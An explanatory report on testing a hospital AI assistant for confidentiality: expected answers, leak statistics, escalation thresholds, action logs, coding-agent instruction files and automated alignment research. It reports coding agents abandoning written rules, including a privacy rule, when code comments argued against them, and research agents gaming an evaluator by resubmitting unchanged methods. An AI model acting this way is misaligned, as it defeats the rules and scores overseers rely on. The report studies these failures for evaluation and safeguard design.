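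Somebody must decide the expected answers. Jordan has given "explicit permission to share this information", but it is unclear whether that includes telling a journalist. The hospital could have two nurses and its privacy officer answer every case separately, and use only the cases on which they agree. This avoids the objection that people disagree about confidentiality but doesn't answer it, so the hospital should keep the disputed cases in a separate file and have the assistant pass similar requests to a person.

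A program that refuses every request never leaks anything. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) therefore measures completed tasks as well as leaks. The hospital should likewise count improper disclosures and improper refusals.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the true leak rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no leaks in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a leak, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the assistant receives 1,000 improper requests a month, the tests cannot rule out three leaks a month. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question, and the answer may depend on how often the nurses leak information now.

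*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) used this rule to evaluate an automatic privacy check on 100 reports about health insurance claims. Without the check, the drafts exposed 280 identifiers, nearly all of them insurers' names and claim numbers. With the check, the estimated upper limit on the share of reports that leak an identifier was 3%.

### Passing cases to a person

"Danger" and "relevant to the patient's care" are both vague. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which lets a condition be true to some degree. The hospital could also have the assistant estimate the probability that a disclosure would be improper, and ask a person when that probability is too high.

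Suppose the hospital considers an improper disclosure 50 times as bad as a needless delay, and *p* is the probability that a disclosure is improper. Sending the information has an expected harm of 50*p*. Asking a person first has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, because the delay is needless only if the disclosure would have been proper. The assistant should send the information when 50*p* is less than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is below 1/51 (about 2%). This deals with the vagueness if the estimates are reliable. The number 50 is a moral judgement, and patients might choose a different number.

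The person who receives the case may also need help. When doctors are unsure whether a public benefit justifies a disclosure, the GMC tells them to consult a legal adviser or a Caldicott guardian, the person responsible for protecting patients' information in a British health organisation.

### Recording what the tests miss

An assistant can pass every test of its replies and still intrude on patients' privacy. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), which ran 374,000 trials with five language models on synthetic patient records, warns that checking only the final answer can miss private data the agent opened. If a nurse asks about a dose and the assistant reads the patient's psychiatric notes before answering, only a log of its actions will show this.

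Other gaps are harder to find. A refusal such as "I can't discuss her cancer results with you" reveals that she has cancer results. A patient may also agree to share everything because her husband is standing beside her. A nurse on the telephone might hear this in her voice, but the assistant receives only the word "yes". Apart from cases like this, the objection that a machine lacks the necessary faculties is weak for confidentiality, since a locked filing cabinet protects records without caring about anyone.

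The hospital should record these gaps, assign someone to review them, and turn each patient complaint into a new test. The GMC already expects doctors to record their decisions to disclose information, so the assistant's record could extend that practice.

### What developers tell their coding agents

Few developers have worked this carefully. In *Implementing Ethics in AI*, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) interviewed eight people on three healthcare AI projects. The developers could think of ways their systems might harm people, but had no method for dealing with those harms.

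Many developers now write instruction files for coding agents, which gives them an obvious place to put ethical requirements. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects. The researchers had two language models compare each section of each file with the Australian government's eight principles for AI, and checked samples by hand. They found at least one matching statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

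| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Contestability (people can challenge a decision) | 1.2% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% |

These figures include instructions that developers may have written purely as good engineering. In the 702 samples that Gao and colleagues read closely, accountability usually meant asking a human for approval, and privacy often meant keeping passwords out of shared code. Fairness meant translating text and helping people with disabilities use the software, and none of the 93 fairness files they read dealt with discrimination.

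The study is good evidence that principles are not too abstract for developers to use. But developers mostly used the parts that convert easily into instructions, and those parts mainly concern the developers themselves. Only 20% of the samples mentioned the software's end users or society.

Agents also don't always follow written instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that older coding agents sometimes broke written rules when the code contained comments with arguments against those rules. One model stopped following a privacy rule for this reason. Gao and colleagues recommend backing up written instructions with permission settings and hooks, which are small programs that run automatically, for example to look for passwords before an agent saves its changes. Only 1.4% of the files with ethical content were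 files for these settings and hooks.

### The first steps that Nallur and colleagues proposed

Nallur and colleagues speculated in 2021 that the first milestone would be an automatic check of whether developers had removed bias from a dataset. Software can now do the arithmetic easily, but somebody still has to choose the fairness measure. Checking items with a fixed form, such as the claim numbers in the insurance reports, takes much less judgement.

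Their second idea, a bot that searches a company's records and reports to a person, is now practical. Gao and colleagues built a classifier that is close to such a bot. They estimate that about 15% of the files it flags contain no ethical statement and that it misses about 11% of the files that do contain one. That is accurate enough for a survey, but a person should check its findings before anyone accuses a company. In *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood used an automated pipeline to look for policy violations in medical chatbots and found inadequate privacy disclosures in 57% of the custom chatbots that can connect to outside services.

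AI agents may also take over audits that need more expertise. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) describes a test in which an agent receives a clinical prediction model, patient data and a written specification, and must carry out a security audit.

Their most ambitious proposal, to infer a company's values from its records, is still doubtful. Instruction files show what a company asks of its agents, but an agent may ignore even excellent instructions, so an auditor would also have to test the agent's behaviour.

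### Ten measurable failures

AI agents can also help improve a model's behaviour once somebody has found a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, social bias and improperly revealing or acting on personal information.

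Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The evaluator then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. This discouraged the agents from improving one result at the expense of the rest.

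For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. For privacy, that test used cases based on European data protection law. The agents' methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. The comparison favoured the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the results.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The improvements may also have made the small models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell in all ten cases, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points for privacy and four other failures, though each drop was within the margin of error. A hospital would want to know whether a more discreet assistant had also become worse at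 doing what nurses ask.

Limiting the work to measurable failures leaves out a great deal. The agents could work only on failures for which someone had built a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have one. Other failures may appear only over days of work, which half an hour of training and a short test cannot capture. The researchers also required each benchmark to have accurate answers, which suits clear breaches of confidence better than cases on which the nurses and the privacy officer disagree.

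### Over-reliance, hidden choices and intrusion

Nallur and colleagues worried that people who rely on automated ethics would stop thinking. The best available evidence is indirect, because it comes from programming. Gao and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI coding assistants often wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure. In their own sample, 57 of the 95 accountability files required human approval before the agent acted, but only 15 called for a human to review the result. A person can quickly approve a plan and feel in control without ever seeing what the agent did.

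Asking a person is a weak safeguard if that person approves everything. Suppose 99% of the disclosures that the assistant refers to a nurse are proper. A nurse who approves them all without reading them will have an excellent record, because she will be right 99% of the time. To test her, the hospital could mix in invented requests that she ought to refuse. If she approves eight out of 20, the hospital learns that she often approves improper requests, which her ordinary record would not show. It could also ask for her decision before showing her the assistant's recommendation, and review some disclosures afterwards.

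The hospital should also be careful about whom it blames. Gao and colleagues mention Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A nurse with ten seconds for each request would be in that position. Giving her more time depends partly on staffing, which changes to the software won't fix.

Automation can hide moral choices in technical details, such as the order of the "unless" clauses or the number 50. De Sanctis and colleagues reduce this risk by linking each clause of a rule to the principle behind it. Their rehabilitation robot encourages a patient who has done too few exercises, for the patient's benefit. If the patient still doesn't continue, it asks what they want, out of respect for their autonomy. The hospital could publish a similar list of clauses and principles, naming whoever made each decision.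 *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives SLEEC rules a precise logic, also places the ethical choices at the stage when people agree on the rules. It still describes an ethical review of the whole system as essential.

Finally, checking whether an assistant keeps confidences can breach them, because the auditor may have to read patients' messages. The hospital can do much of its testing on synthetic records, as *Accessed, never disclosed* did. For audits of real cases, the GMC's conditions for local clinical audit are a sensible model. Staff may use identifiable information only if using anonymous information is not practicable, and patients must be able to find out about the audit and object to it.
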